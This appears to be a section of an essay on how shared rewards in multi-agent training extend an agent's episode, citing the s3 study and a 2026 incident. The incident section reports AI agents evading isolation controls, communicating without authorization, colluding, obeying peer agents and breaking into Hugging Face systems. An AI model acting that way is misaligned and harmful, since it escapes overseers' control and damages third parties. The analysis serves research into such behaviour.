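The episode clearly grows when agents can help one another and share the result. Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s3*, trained teams of four copies of a small model. The agents work at the same time, each on its own copy of the task, with no assigned roles. They can exchange messages but can't see each other's reasoning. The team's reward is:

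$$R=W\left(1-0.25\,\frac{\text{tokens the team wrote}}{\text{tokens the team could have written}}\right)$$

$W$ is 1 if at least one agent reaches the correct answer and 0 otherwise. A team that succeeds with half of its allowance earns 0.875. Eight teams attempt each problem separately, and GRPO turns their rewards into advantages. Every token a team's agents write gets that team's advantage, so an agent that sends a useful message but never finds the answer gets the same credit as the teammate who submits the answer. The other seven teams supply only the baseline, because they can't communicate with this team.

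In one task, each agent received a private number, and the team succeeded if any agent submitted all four numbers in order. Teams trained with a shared reward succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 13% when each agent was rewarded only for its own submission. Sending a number helped only the other agents, so under individual rewards agents increasingly waited to read the others' numbers first, and many stopped sending their own. With the shared reward, about 80% of the teams learned to have each agent announce its number once. Teams trained to imitate successful teams, without reinforcement learning, succeeded 35% of the time.

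In a second task, agents searched a branching set of rooms for an exit that any of them could find alone. Without messages, the success rate of teams with a shared reward fell by 19 percentage points. But separate rewards worked about as well as a shared one, because teammates' reports helped each agent earn its own reward. Cooperation can therefore develop under separate rewards when it benefits each agent, and a shared reward matters when helping doesn't benefit the helper. Jha and colleagues trained each version only once, on models with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters, so the exact gaps are uncertain. But the difference between 93% and 13% is large enough to be convincing, especially as the agents' messages show how sharing broke down.

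By the causal test, the episode for a message in these teams lasts until the whole attempt ends. It includes a teammate reading the message, changing its plan and submitting an answer, because all these events can affect the reward that multiplies the message's gradient. Treating each agent's transcript as an episode would put the boundary too early.

### Agents that gave up their own score

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' messages and reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* and found that about 1,200 agents had communicated without authorization and about 700 had joined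 the attack.

Some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results could help the others. Several ended or broke their own runs this way. They often had less to lose than it appears, because many volunteers had little budget left or believed they had already lost their chance of a passing score. One agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated but agreed after others urged it on, reasoning that its own utility was "maybe already near zero". Another prepared an experiment but dropped it because the risk to its own task was too high.

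Self-interest was also common. An AI-assisted analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak found that 97 were interested in their own evaluation scores, and 21 mentioned helping peers or the group, or returning favors. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

OpenAI believes the unauthorized communication started "due to generalization from multi-agent training" (*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI trains its most advanced models to exchange information through a collaboration tool in settings where cooperation helps. In rare cases, agents without the tool improvised other ways to communicate during training, and training reinforced this. More serious cases, such as sharing data that agents weren't supposed to share, rose sharply during one training run. This explains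 why the agents looked for each other, but not necessarily why some gave up their own score. In its summary, OpenAI didn't specify whether cooperating agents shared a reward in training.

A forum post about the incident proposed that they did. Suppose five agents each have a 30% chance of succeeding. One of them could abandon its own work and run an experiment that raises the others' chances to 40%:

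| Reward credited to this agent | If it continues its own work | If it runs the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Its own result | 0.30 | 0 |
| Number of agents that succeed | 1.50 | 1.60 |
| 1 if any agent succeeds | 0.83 | 0.87 |

Either shared reward would train the agent to make the sacrifice. The evaluations had no shared score, so under this hypothesis the agents were repeating behavior that training had rewarded.

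A commenter objected that following instructions could produce the same behavior. Agents often delegate parts of a task to other agents. If training rewards these helpers based on the lead agent's result, they may learn to follow any request in the messages around them without considering the group's interests. During the incident, some agents assigned work to others and recruited volunteers for the risky experiments. Sacrifices should depend on the expected benefit to the group if the shared-reward hypothesis is right, and on instructions and pressure if the objection is right.

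The evidence fits both explanations. Some agents gave in to pressure, as we would expect if they were following instructions. Others offered help without being asked and described it as altruistic, and the agent that dropped its experiment had weighed the benefit to the group against its own risk. An OpenAI researcher told Wijk and colleagues that training to collaborate might explain why agents treated others' requests as instructions, but their investigation did not cover how the behavior arose in training. OpenAI is now building training environments that teach models to distrust unauthorized instructions, which addresses the commenter's explanation more directly than the shared-reward one.

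Both explanations imply that an agent's episode extends past its own work, including the one in which the agent gets credit for the result of the agent in charge. Training with separate rewards could teach agents to trade information, as in the search for the exit, but it would not favor giving up a score for nothing in return.

### Copies that might choose alike

A model might also help other samples even when training rewards each sample separately. Samples in a group come from the same policy, and often from the same prompt. A model that understands this could reason that the others will probably make the same choice it does. It would then compare what happens if all of them help with what happens if none do, and might decide to help.

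Suppose two agents with the same policy can each take 1 point or give the other agent 3. If both give, each gets 3, and if both take, each gets 1. The table shows the rewards when the policy gives half the time, with the average update for a parameter that sets the log-odds of giving:

| Reward credited to an agent | If it gives | If it takes | Average update toward giving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own, with the other agent choosing independently | 1.5 | 2.5 | −0.25 |
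| The total for both agents | 5 | 3 | +0.5 |
| Its own, if the other agent always makes the same choice | 3 | 1 | +0.5 |

An agent that reasons about copies uses the last row. The plain policy gradient with separate rewards follows the first row, because it samples the two choices independently. An agent's partner is equally generous whether the agent gives or takes, so giving always lowers its own reward by 1 point. The policy's average reward would rise if it gave more often, but no agent's update credits its choice for the other agent's generosity.

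In a footnote, Carlsmith compares algorithms of this kind to causal decision theory, in which an agent should judge an action only by what it causes. In the main rival, evidential decision theory, the agent should also consider what the action indicates, such as how a copy of the agent has probably chosen. He makes the comparison because these algorithms reinforce actions that raise the reward within an episode, but not the policies that would have led to a better starting position. The comparison is about the training algorithm, and a model trained this way could still reason according to either theory.

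Training with separate rewards therefore discourages a sample from helping another when doing so lowers its own reward, but the effect can be too weak to remove the behavior. If the policy gives 99% of the time, the average update is only about −0.01, one twenty-fifth of its size at 50%. If it always gives, there is no update, because training never samples the alternative. Training may also contain few situations where such help is possible.

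Using shared rewards in some tasks may strengthen the reasoning about copies. In the example, an agent gets the same +0.5 push toward giving whether it gave because the reward was shared or because it expected its copy to do the same. The two motives lead to different behavior only when rewards are separate. In that case, a model that gives up some of its own reward to help a copy is acting for a result outside its incentivized episode.

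Selection between whole models can reward help between samples even when each update doesn't. If trainers compare two models by running many copies of each, the copies that give to each other average 3 points and the copies that take average 1, so the trainers keep the model that gives. Krueger and colleagues saw a related effect when population-based training taught agents to cooperate.
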